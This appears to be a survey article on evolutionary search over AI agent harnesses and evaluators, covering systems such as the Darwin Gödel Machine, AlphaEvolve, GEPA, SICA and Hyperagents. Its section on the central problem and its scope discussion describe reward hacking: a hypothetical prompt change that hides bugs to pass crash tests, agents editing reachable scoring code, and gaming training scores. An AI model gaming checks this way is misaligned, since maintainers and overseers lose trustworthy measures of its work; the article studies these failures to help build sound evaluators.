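# Evolutionary search over agent programs: archives, evaluators and the risk of optimising against a fixed score

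## What is evolved, and the loop that evolves it

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it act: the prompts it receives, the tools it can call, the memory it carries between steps and the control flow that links them. Engineers mostly write this program by hand, but since about 2024 researchers have also produced it by evolutionary search, a family of methods modelled loosely on natural selection. A language model writes altered versions of the agent's program, an automatic test scores each one, and the search stores the scored versions and uses them to produce more. The same method, applied to other kinds of program, has found new mathematical constructions and faster code for Google's data centres. The quality of the test limits the quality of the results, because the search has no other information about which version is better.

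### A coding agent with two tools

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began their search with a very simple coding agent. It has one tool that runs commands in a Unix shell and another that views, creates and edits files. The file tool always shows the whole file and edits it by overwriting all of it. The agent starts from a single prompt, which gives the location of a code repository, describes a problem to fix and explains how to run the repository's tests. The model then chooses one action at a time. It might open a likely file, write a new version, run the tests, read the error and try again. When the model stops, the changed repository is the agent's answer.

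The model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and changing them takes more training. Everything else in the agent is the harness: the prompt's wording, the two tools and their descriptions, the code that passes a tool's output back to the model, and the rule for when to stop. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time $t$ as $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. The weights are $\theta$ and the harness is $\Sigma$, which they call the scaffold and divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

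Most work on evolving agents holds the model weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the harness $\Sigma$. One reason is the cost of training. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that retrain their own models, but left this for later because of the computation it would take. A harness is also text, so a language model can read and edit it, and a person can inspect or undo the edit. With the weights fixed, any gain must come from using the same model differently, which makes results easier to interpret.

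### One turn of the loop

In outline the search runs like this:

```
archive = { the starting program, with its score and feedback }
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose one candidate from the archive
    child  = mutate(parent, feedback from the parent's evaluation)
    score, feedback = evaluate(child, search set)
    if the child works at all:
        add the child, its score and its feedback to the archive
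return the candidate with the highest score
```

A *candidate* is one version of the program under search. A *mutation* is a change to a candidate, which is then called the parent. A language model usually writes the mutation after reading the parent's code and some record of how it failed, whereas mutations in older evolutionary computation were random. The *evaluator* is the code, tests or judging model that runs a candidate and returns a *score*, often with feedback such as error logs. The search ranks candidates by this score, which is called fitness in evolutionary computation. The *search set* is the set of tasks used to compute the score. The *archive* stores earlier candidates, including some that are not the best, and *parent selection* is the rule for choosing which of them to change next. A candidate's *lineage* is its chain of parents back to the starting program.

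In an invented example, the two-tool agent, candidate 0, solves 12 of the 60 bug-fixing tasks in the search set, a score of 20%. Some turns later the archive holds eleven more candidates, and parent selection draws number 7, which solved 18 tasks and is a child of number 3. The mutating model receives number 7's code and the log of one failure. In the log, the agent opens a 4,000-line file, the tool cuts off the output, and the agent then overwrites the file with only the part that was shown, deleting the rest. So the model adds two options to the edit tool, one to view a range of lines and one to replace a single passage without changing the rest of the file.

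The result is candidate 12. The evaluator starts it in an isolated container, gives it each of the 60 tasks in a fresh copy of the repository, and after each attempt runs tests the agent could not access. Candidate 12 solves 21 tasks, or 35%. It enters the archive with its score, its logs and a pointer to its parent, and its lineage is 0, 3, 7, 12. In the next iteration, parent selection may pick candidate 12, candidate 7 again, or a candidate that scored lower than both.

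### Evolving a solution and evolving the agent

The loop can evolve programs other than agents, and the best-known searches did. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that paired a pretrained language model with an evaluator to search for short functions, such as ones that construct a mathematical object. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares FunSearch with its Google DeepMind successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluation that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, can spend hours evaluating one candidate, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger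 models.

An AlphaEvolve user writes a starting program, uses comments to mark the blocks that may change, and supplies a function called `evaluate` that returns one or more numbers to maximise. On each turn, the system draws a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt with several other earlier programs as inspiration, usually including their scores. Language models then generate edits in search-and-replace form. The original version used a fast model to generate many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ideas. The system applies the edits, runs `evaluate` on the resulting child program and stores it.

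The `evaluate` function can be very short. If the goal is to find the largest possible graph with a given property, the function runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks that the property holds, and returns the graph's size. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. The system also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

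A packing algorithm, a GPU kernel or a scheduling rule is a solution program, meaning that people use the program itself once the search ends. The two-tool coding agent is a program that writes solutions, so an improvement to it matters only through its effect on later tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between changing the program under construction and changing the agent that constructs it, and places AlphaEvolve's search over algorithms in the first category. Finding a better algorithm does not by itself make the system better at finding the next one.

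Agents are usually more expensive to score than solution programs, because the evaluator must run a language model through many steps on many tasks instead of just executing a program. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, costs about $350, and that a search of 80 iterations costs about $22,000 and takes two weeks. The cost depends heavily on the model and the tasks. Testing on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, cost them $5 with a cheaper model. Solution programs can also be expensive to score. Evaluating a single AlphaEvolve candidate can take on the order of 100 compute-hours, and some of AlphaEvolve's evaluators train a whole machine-learning model.

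The scores of agents are also noisier. A fixed program that builds a graph will build the same graph tomorrow. A language model picks its words partly at random, and one different step early in a task can end in a different patch. The high price per task then keeps the number of tasks small, which leaves little to average over. Take candidates 7 and 12 again, with 18 and 21 tasks solved. If both had exactly the same ability, say an independent 30% chance on every task, the standard deviation of a single score would be

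$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{60}} \approx 0.059,$$

or about 6 percentage points, and the child would beat its parent by three tasks or more about three times in ten through luck alone. Real tasks vary less between reruns than this, because some are easy every time and others hopeless. But there is a further error that rerunning the same tasks cannot remove: 60 tasks are a small sample of the work anyone wants the agent to do.

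Some solution programs share that last difficulty. A scheduling rule has to handle workloads that arrive after the search has ended, so its evaluator also tests it on only a sample. A problem like the graph differs most, because the evaluator checks the exact property the mathematician asked for and no later use can prove the answer wrong.

### Where the method comes from

Programs that alter programs are older than language models. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules. Genetic programming, which John Koza developed from the late 1980s, ran the loop with an automatic score. It changed code blindly, by altering pieces at random or swapping pieces between two parent programs, and many of the resulting programs were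 useless.

FunSearch uses a language model to mutate programs, in place of blind mutation. Davis (2024) described it this way in a review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, but thought the excitement about it unwarranted and its contribution to mathematics not unusually great. He wrote the review more than a year before AlphaEvolve, which has produced a good deal broader results.

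In 2024, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* applied the loop to agents rather than solutions, with one fixed agent writing the new ones. AlphaEvolve appeared in 2025, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists later open-source frameworks, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, the coding agent being evolved also writes the changes to its own code. More recently, *DarwinX* applied selection to a population of harnesses around a frozen model, admitting a new harness only if it extends the range of tasks solved without lowering performance on other tasks.

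### From proof to benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes half its name from a theoretical design in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Useful means useful for a stated goal, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step $t$ to the end of its life at $T$:

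$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ the possibly unknown probability distribution over the environment's responses.

The machine begins with an ordinary method of acting, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and $u$. The searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the rewrites the machine accepts are globally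 optimal, given its axioms and resources.

To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that some true statements cannot be proved in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and a machine with limited time also misses those whose proofs are too long to find.

In practice, nobody can prove in advance whether a change to an agent built on a language model will improve it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test-running tool, which may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. They therefore run the altered agent on a benchmark and accept the result as evidence.

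Testing changes on a benchmark instead of proving them useful makes the search possible, but gives up most of what the proof offered. A theorem about $u$ covers the machine's whole expected future, while a benchmark gives a noisy measurement on only the tasks it contains. A search that follows measured results can also get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no small change improves although much better ones exist. Zhang and colleagues keep an archive partly for this reason. They also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a coding task. This is plausible but needs its own evidence. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement, and find that existing systems have improved the way they produce later updates only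 in limited settings.

Even with proofs, a Gödel machine would still depend on a utility function $u$ that a person wrote. If $u$ were badly chosen, the machine would get provably better at the wrong thing.

### The central problem

Selection rewards whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be the ability anyone wanted. Suppose that many of the 60 bug-fixing tasks concern crashes, and that their tests check only that the program no longer crashes. A mutation adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to catch any error a function raises and return an empty value. The score rises from 35% to 45%, but each of the six extra passes hides a bug that is still there, and a maintainer who accepted the patches would be worse off than with an open bug report. The search cannot distinguish this candidate from one that debugs better, so it will tend to choose the candidate as a parent, and the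 line will spread through its descendants. A gain that comes from a defect in the evaluator is called an *evaluator exploit*, or reward hacking. Scores can also mislead without any such defect. If a harness is fitted to the quirks of a few projects in the search set, its gain disappears on a *held-out set* of tasks not used in the search, a problem called *overfitting*. And when scores are noisy, the highest of many is partly due to luck, an effect that statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

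Software tests are prone to this problem because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a passing test checks only selected behaviour. The problem arises even in mathematics, where definitions are exact and evaluators can be a few lines long. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the ways of rewarding candidates that steered the search towards valid solutions.

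## Choosing which parts of the agent may change

Before the search starts, its designer has to decide which parts of the agent a mutation may change. A narrow search changes only the wording of a few prompts, while the widest searches can change any file the agent runs on, including the code that writes the next mutation. A wider scope allows more improvements, but also more changes that raise the score without making the agent better. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes its main distinction between text that an unchanged program reads, such as instructions and stored notes, and the program itself, meaning its tools, control loops and recovery code.

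### Changing the text around a fixed program

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves only an agent's prompts and keeps its code and model weights fixed. The agent is a set of modules joined by ordinary code, and each module is a language-model call with its own prompt. Each mutation rewrites one module's prompt, working through the modules in turn.

GEPA first splits its training tasks into feedback tasks and selection tasks. It draws a parent, runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks and records what the module read and wrote. A language model then receives the current prompt, this record, the score and any text the evaluator produced while scoring, such as a compiler's error message. It works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new prompt. GEPA runs the changed agent on the same batch and discards it unless the score went up. It runs the agents it keeps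 on all the selection tasks, and the search returns the one with the best average there. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

One of the evolved prompts is for the module that writes the second search query when a question needs more than one document. It started as a single sentence and grew to about a page. Most of its instructions would help on any question, such as to look for the missing piece and not to rephrase what the first search already found. But it also contains a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which probably came from a training question. A prompt can store facts about the search set as easily as it stores methods. Splitting the tasks limits the damage, because a memorised fact about a feedback task does not raise the score on the selection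 tasks. But the search also uses the selection tasks repeatedly, and Wei and colleagues point out that a set used this way is no longer independent of the candidates, even if it stays secret.

A search can go a step beyond prompts and change the guidance and skills of a finished coding agent, which are its standing instructions and its written procedures for particular kinds of work. Yu and Yang (2026), in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, evolve these files in a system called EvE and leave the agent's own program unchanged. In each of 15 rounds, two agents with different guidance start from identical workspaces, which hold eight earlier solutions, four earlier sets of guidance, and the scores and logs of both. Each agent writes a new solution and may revise its guidance, and a check afterwards enforces a limit on which files it may change. The evaluator scores only the solutions. Each set of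 guidance gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, based on which agent's solution won.

The task in Yu and Yang's experiment was to redesign part of a neural network that infers a rule from example pairs, so that a network trained on five examples would still work when given ten. Both EvE runs reached almost the same low error. With the initial guidance frozen, one run came close to that error and the other stalled. Yu and Yang then froze the best guidance from each finished EvE run and started a new search with it. One of these runs stalled at a higher error than any other, probably because its guidance suited the end of a search and a new search needs bolder changes. Two runs per condition are too few to support their claim that continuous adaptation is absolutely necessary. Still, the result suggests that guidance can overfit to the stage of the search that produced it.

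*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole harness fixed, including its guidance, and evolves the starting state of each fresh run, which consists of a task prompt and, usually, a folder of earlier work. A mutation picks a type of task and one or two parents. For example, "Continue" asks the new agent to refine what works, and "Ablation" asks it to add or remove one component at a time. The folder holds a copy of each parent's workspace, with its code, recorded attempts and notes, but without the folder that the parent inherited, so inheritance goes back one generation. The new agent may study this material or ignore it.

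The search here produces a pipeline that makes predictions from tables of data, and the agent that writes the pipeline does not improve. Tan and colleagues tested the method on 16 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where teams compete on such predictions. An inherited folder can pass on choices that happen to suit the five fixed data splits used for scoring, so Tan and colleagues submitted pipelines to Kaggle only after every search had ended. The selected pipelines ranked above 71.1% of human teams on average, against 61.2% for a single agent on one long run. When every agent started from scratch, the average was 65.8% under the same stopping rule and 67.3% with the full budget. Restarting and keeping the best result accounts for about half of the advantage over the single run, and inheritance for the rest, although Tan and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the causal effect of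 inheritance.

### Changing the code

Once mutations can write code, the search can change how many model calls an agent makes, in what order, and what happens to their outputs. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), the search can edit only one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. For example, a `forward` function might get three answers from the model, then use a fourth call to criticise them and choose one to return. A designer, the meta agent, reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and implements it as a new `forward` function. It reviews the draft twice to check that the idea is new, and the evaluator then tests the function on validation tasks. If the code fails, the designer may revise it up to five times. The designer never changes, so its designs can improve only if the archive becomes richer.

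Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, drop the separate designer. Their system, SICA, takes the best agent in the archive and asks it to look through the archive, identify an improvement and make it in its own codebase. Every prompt, tool and sub-agent is open to change. "Best" means the highest utility. For a benchmark score $p$ between 0 and 1, a cost of $c$ dollars and a time of $t$ seconds per problem, this is

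$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

with the result halved if the agent runs out of time. The formula also shows how easily a score departs from what its designer wanted. An agent that gave up at once on every problem, at almost no cost, would earn nearly 0.5, the same as one that solved everything at \$10 and just under five minutes apiece.

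SICA's first agent could edit a file only by overwriting it, and it soon wrote itself tools for changing a range of lines or applying a patch. At iteration 9 it added a tool that uses the code's syntax tree to find where a name is defined. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the tool exploited their choice of benchmarks, which were mostly in Python. It would be useful for Python work but might not help a team that works in Rust.

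SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about \$7,000. The same 50 tasks helped choose which agent did the editing, so both figures are search-set scores. The success rate also fluctuated, from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at 13 and 53% at 14. On mathematics and science exam questions, scores improved little. The reasoning model inside the agent already answered most of them, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted its reasoning.

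### What the mutating model sees, and how it edits

A score shows that a candidate failed but not why, so most searches also give the designer logs and earlier candidates. The archive soon grows too long to show in full. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) therefore describes the fixed designer's loop as having a separate step that selects which archived agents the designer sees before it produces the next one.

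More detailed feedback makes better repairs possible, but it also carries more of the search set into the agent. For example, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt that plans each mutation in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The prompt contains the agent's code, the log of one attempt, the bug report, the agent's patch, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. The agent has no access to those tests while it works on the task, but the model that plans its next version does. The prompt includes an instruction to propose an improvement that is not specific to any one issue or repository. This probably stops the crudest copying, but it does little against a tool that looks general and happens to suit the way a few projects write their tests.

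An edit can be a full rewrite or a patch. GEPA replaces a whole prompt, and the fixed designer writes each `forward` function from scratch. Full rewrites work for short pieces and let one mutation abandon the parent's structure altogether. Agents that edit a large codebase use patches, which change only a few passages. Patches also leave a usable history, so Zhang and colleagues could rebuild an evolved agent without its changes to one component by removing the patches to that component's files.

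Two parents can contribute to one child. Tan and colleagues consider the swaps used in genetic programming ill-suited to text and code, so AgentGA has a model combine the parents instead. In a "Merge" run, the new agent receives both parents' folders, builds on one and borrows from the other. GEPA's candidates all have the same modules, so it can merge them more mechanically, taking some prompts from one parent and the rest from the other. A merge is most promising when the parents succeed on different tasks, but the child may inherit what each parent had memorised.

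### Editing the procedure that writes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten step determines what the agent should improve, and the agent then makes that improvement. *Hyperagents*, a follow-up with the same first author, makes that step editable. A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts: a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. Both start out minimal. The task agent makes one model call. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left. In each iteration, the search draws a parent from the archive, the parent's meta agent edits it to produce a child, and the evaluator scores the child.

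In the main experiments, the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of iterations and the rule for parent selection stayed outside the editable program. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to coding on Polyglot, to predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, and to writing a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move.

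For comparison, they ran a version whose first meta agent wrote every edit, which reproduces the fixed-designer approach, and a version without an archive, in which each new agent replaced the last. They also ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine and a copy whose planning step they had rewritten by hand for the new tasks. The table gives median test scores from five runs on the two non-coding tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

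| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| First meta agent kept throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
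| Existing handwritten solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the initial agent scored zero for giving answers in a format the evaluator could not read. An agent that uses the right format should score about 0.5 by guessing, and one evolved version that accepted 99% of papers scored 0.49. The handwritten reviewer's 0.630 is a better comparison, and it lies inside the hyperagents' interval. The format problem probably also explains most of the zeros in the table. The runs with a frozen meta agent scored below 0.13 on a yes-or-no question, which suggests that most of them never produced readable answers, so the gap between the methods is weak evidence of how well each improves judgement.

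The robot result is more convincing because the test task differed from the training task. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the test, they had to make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly, the obvious choice, produces a robot that stands tall and stays there. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump. The evidence covers one robot and two tasks. The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine came close, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant on either task. Their lead over the other three systems was significant at p < 0.05, but with five runs the test used can barely reach that level even if all the runs agree.

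On Polyglot, the training score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The test score, on the full benchmark, rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280). The main text describes the full benchmark as largely unseen during training, while an appendix describes it as 165 unseen tasks. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 0.142 to 0.307 on the full benchmark, so the hyperagents roughly matched but did not overtake a system built for coding.

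### Is a better coder better at editing itself?

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both assume that a better coding agent also writes better changes to itself. This is plausible for coding, because changing an agent and solving a benchmark task both require finding the right file in a repository, editing it without breaking anything else and running the result. An agent that gains a safer editing tool can use it on its next task and on its own code. Consistent with this, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved less when a frozen first version of the agent wrote all the edits.

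But before anyone can write a change, someone or something must work out why the agent fails and think of a remedy. A benchmark of well-described bugs tests this much less than it tests writing the change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the handwritten planning step handled this diagnosis. On Polyglot, the system also used different models to solve the benchmark tasks (o3-mini) and make the self-edits (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The two models shared only the harness, and a change that helps one may not help the other. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also cites a finding from a related system, HGM, that an agent's current benchmark score does not always match its potential for later self-improvement. HGM therefore evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

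The argument is much weaker outside coding. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent that gets better at writing poetry has not become better at modifying its own code. To test whether the two skills are separate, they took evolved agents from the paper-review and robot runs and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each agent's meta agent then produced new task agents for 50 iterations without changing itself. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine improved the test score by 0.0, while hyperagents improved it by 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, with results from single runs ranging from 0.0 to 0.56. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from skill at editing agents rather than skill at the old tasks.

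The evolved meta agents kept a record of scores across versions, stored notes on what had worked, and checked whether a reviewer had started accepting nearly every paper. These habits are useful for many tasks, which fits the transfer result. But scores on the new task again started at zero because the answer format was unreadable, so part of the 0.620 may come from having learned to look for that kind of fault. A search that started from the initial hyperagent and could keep editing its meta agent reached 0.610 after 200 iterations, compared with 0.640 for one that started from transferred hyperagents. The difference was not significant, so the transferred skill gave the search a head start but perhaps no lasting advantage.

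### How wide to set the scope

A sensible rule is to let the search change only the smallest part of the agent that contains the likely cause of its failures. The logs usually show which part that is. If the agent misreads its instructions, a prompt search may be enough, and a person can check the result by reading it. If its only editing tool overwrites whole files, a new tool will help more than better wording. Widening the scope can improve results. Wei and colleagues cite a spreadsheet benchmark in which opening the runtime code to change, as well as the written skills, added about 6 to 11 percentage points across four models, though not at matched cost. But deeper changes affect more of the agent's decisions, and Zhou and colleagues note that they are harder to attribute or reverse. The scope should therefore widen only when a narrower search has stopped improving and there are enough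 held-out tasks to distinguish a general improvement from overfitting.

Letting the meta agent change makes most sense for tasks far from coding, where nobody has yet written a good improvement procedure by hand. There is less reason to let parent selection change. In a side experiment with hyperagents, the average test score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with a rule that the agents could rewrite, and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. The differences were not significant, and they give no reason to abandon a fixed rule, which makes runs comparable.

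The evaluator, task data, hidden tests and records of results should stay outside the editable part, however much of the agent may change. A score is evidence about an agent only if the agent can affect it in no way other than doing the tasks. If a mutation can reach the scoring code, changing one line can raise the score more than any real improvement to the agent. Candidates would also stop being comparable, since each might have its own scoring rule. SICA partly broke this rule because two of its benchmarks were defined in the agent's own codebase, where an edit could reach them unless something else protected them.

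An agent can still be free to rewrite its own checks, such as a critic that reads a patch before the agent submits it. Wei and colleagues allow changes to these checks but forbid changes to the final assessment. The machine that runs the candidates has to enforce this boundary, since an agent can easily ignore an instruction in a prompt. Even then, the boundary stops only direct tampering. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still game its training score when the test tasks are hidden.

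## Building the evaluator

The evaluator is the only part of the search loop that depends on the task. The code that draws a parent, requests a mutation and stores the child works the same way for bug-fixing agents as for packing algorithms, and it gets all its information about the task by calling the evaluator. Software engineers would call such an evaluator pluggable, because someone with a new problem can write a new evaluation function and leave the search code unchanged.

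### One function for any task

For a coding agent, the evaluation function might look like this:

```
function evaluate(candidate):
    if the candidate fails a validity check:
        return valid = false, score = 0, feedback = the error
    for each task in the search set:
        run the candidate on the task in a fresh sandbox,
            with limits on time and spending
        run tests that the candidate cannot read or change
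        record the result, the cost and the log
    return valid = true,
           score = share of tasks passed,
           feedback = logs from some of the failures
```

Besides the score and the feedback, the function returns `valid`, which the engine can use to keep broken candidates out of the archive.

AlphaEvolve's `evaluate` function is one version of this interface. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes another in OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's design. Its controller sends new programs to a pool of evaluators and stores the scored results in a database. OpenEvolve maximises a single number, so a user with several objectives has to combine them first. Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve as a cloud product (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

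To test how far one engine can replace another, the same group ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve with default settings on ten problems, from moving data between clouds to controlling network congestion (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Let the Barbarians In*). Each search took at most eight hours and cost at most \$30. They used two language models per problem, which gave 20 comparisons. Counting ties, OpenEvolve had the best result in 9, ShinkaEvolve in 8 and GEPA in 6, so no engine was clearly the right choice for problems of this sort.

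### Which tasks suit the search

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as applicable to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues found that, in practice, searches work best on a narrower range of problems, where the change affects only a small part of a system, it is easy to tell whether two candidates are correct and which is better, and evaluation is quick and cheap.

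A load balancer meets all these conditions. Its core is short, the imbalance between machines can be measured as a number, and any assignment is correct if every query reaches a copy of the right service. A consensus protocol, which lets the machines in a distributed system agree on shared data, is a poor fit because its behaviour depends on how state management, communication and failure detection interact. Database query plans are hard to check because no procedure can decide, for every pair of plans, whether they return the same results. The designer can sometimes avoid this problem by restricting the mutations. Reordering the rows and columns of a table never changes its contents, so if the search is limited to reorderings, the evaluator only has to check that nothing is missing.

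A search may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations, so if each one costs hundreds of dollars, the total can reach hundreds of thousands. Cheng and colleagues also advise against evolving a solution to a problem that an existing solver, such as one for integer linear programming, can handle directly.

A coding agent partly meets these standards. Its harness is small and easy to change separately from the model, but its tests check only some of the behaviour that matters, and each score takes a lot of compute. Much of the work in building an evaluator for agents goes into addressing these two weaknesses.

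### Validity checks come before the score

A validity check decides whether a candidate should receive a score. In one of Cheng and colleagues' problems, a policy had to run a job on spot instances, which are cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. Their evaluator first checked the candidate's syntax and interface, and it counted a policy as valid only if every job met its deadline. Zhang and colleagues require that a self-editing agent's code compiles and that the agent can still edit a codebase, since an agent that can't do so can neither solve tasks nor produce children.

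According to the follow-up by Cheng and colleagues, the ShinkaEvolve engine breeds only from correct programs, while OpenEvolve doesn't have this restriction. An OpenEvolve user therefore has to check validity in the evaluation function and give invalid programs a score too low to win.

Returning validity separately from the score helps, because a zero may mean either that an agent answered every question wrongly or that the evaluator could not read its answers, and the two problems need different fixes. The first paper-review agent in *Hyperagents* scored 0.0 because of its answer format, and a validity flag would have distinguished this from a zero for wrong answers.

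### The main measure

The main measure should track the result people want, on tasks as varied as those the candidate will later handle. Cheng and colleagues call these properties fidelity and generality. Their evaluator for scheduling database transactions used a simulator in which every operation takes one unit of time. This is good enough to show which schedules avoid conflicts over the same data, but it cannot reward schedules that handle slow operations well, so the search does not select for them.

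An evaluator's rules matter as much as the score it returns. In the transaction problem, the scheduler initially had to choose an order in time proportional to the number of transactions, without knowing in advance everything each transaction would read or write. Under these rules, the search only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the models had probably seen in training. Without these rules, it found better schedules by trying each transaction in every position, which takes much longer. Both schedulers were right for their own evaluators, but only the first would be usable in a live database.

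A narrow set of test cases causes overfitting. When Cheng and colleagues evolved a spot-instance policy on a single pattern of machine availability, the policy did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set. In the main experiment, the search used a 30% sample of the recorded availability traces for each configuration, and the final results came from the full set. This is a useful safeguard, but the full set is not entirely held out because it includes the traces that guided the search.

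### Combining several measures

One of the problems concerned databases that send every row of a table to a language model. The model can reuse earlier work when consecutive rows begin with the same text, so the aim was to reorder the table to increase the share of reused text, the hit rate, without spending long on the reordering. Cheng and colleagues used this score:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{hit rate} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{runtime}}.$$

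With equal weights, the trade-off between hit rate and runtime depends on how long the program runs and the unit of time. If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from 9 to 3 adds 0.075 to the score, enough to offset a loss of 15 percentage points in hit rate. Cutting it from 90 to 30, also a threefold improvement, offsets a loss of only about 2 points. If runtime were in milliseconds, it would barely affect the score. The evolved program ran about three times faster at a similar hit rate, so the formula did no harm here. But a faster program with a much lower hit rate could also have scored higher, so anyone who writes such a score should work out a few of these trade-offs by hand before running the search.

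Cheng and colleagues also had trouble choosing weights when balancing load across GPUs, and settled on a plain average of balance and runtime. They suggest that future systems could show researchers pairs of solutions and infer the weights from their choices. If a requirement must be met, it is simpler to make it a validity check. The spot-instance evaluator didn't need a monetary value for a missed deadline, because any policy that missed one was invalid. An engine can also keep the measures separate and store the best candidates on each, if its archive supports this.

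### Tests and judging models

Tests take little compute and are repeatable, but they only work when a program can check the answer. A program can't check a summary of a book chapter this way. A judging model can grade the summary, but the judge's mistakes then become part of the score.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes in their own judge in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. The judge, a language model, read 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks and assessed whether each score came from the ability the benchmark was meant to test. On one set of runs that people had also labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent copied a published solution, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent worked out the answer itself. Suppose a judge with similar error rates graded patches, accepting 76% of the good ones and 17% of the bad ones. A real improvement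 of 20 percentage points in the share of good patches would then appear as about 12. These error rates come from ordinary runs. They will probably be higher among evolved candidates, because a search favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

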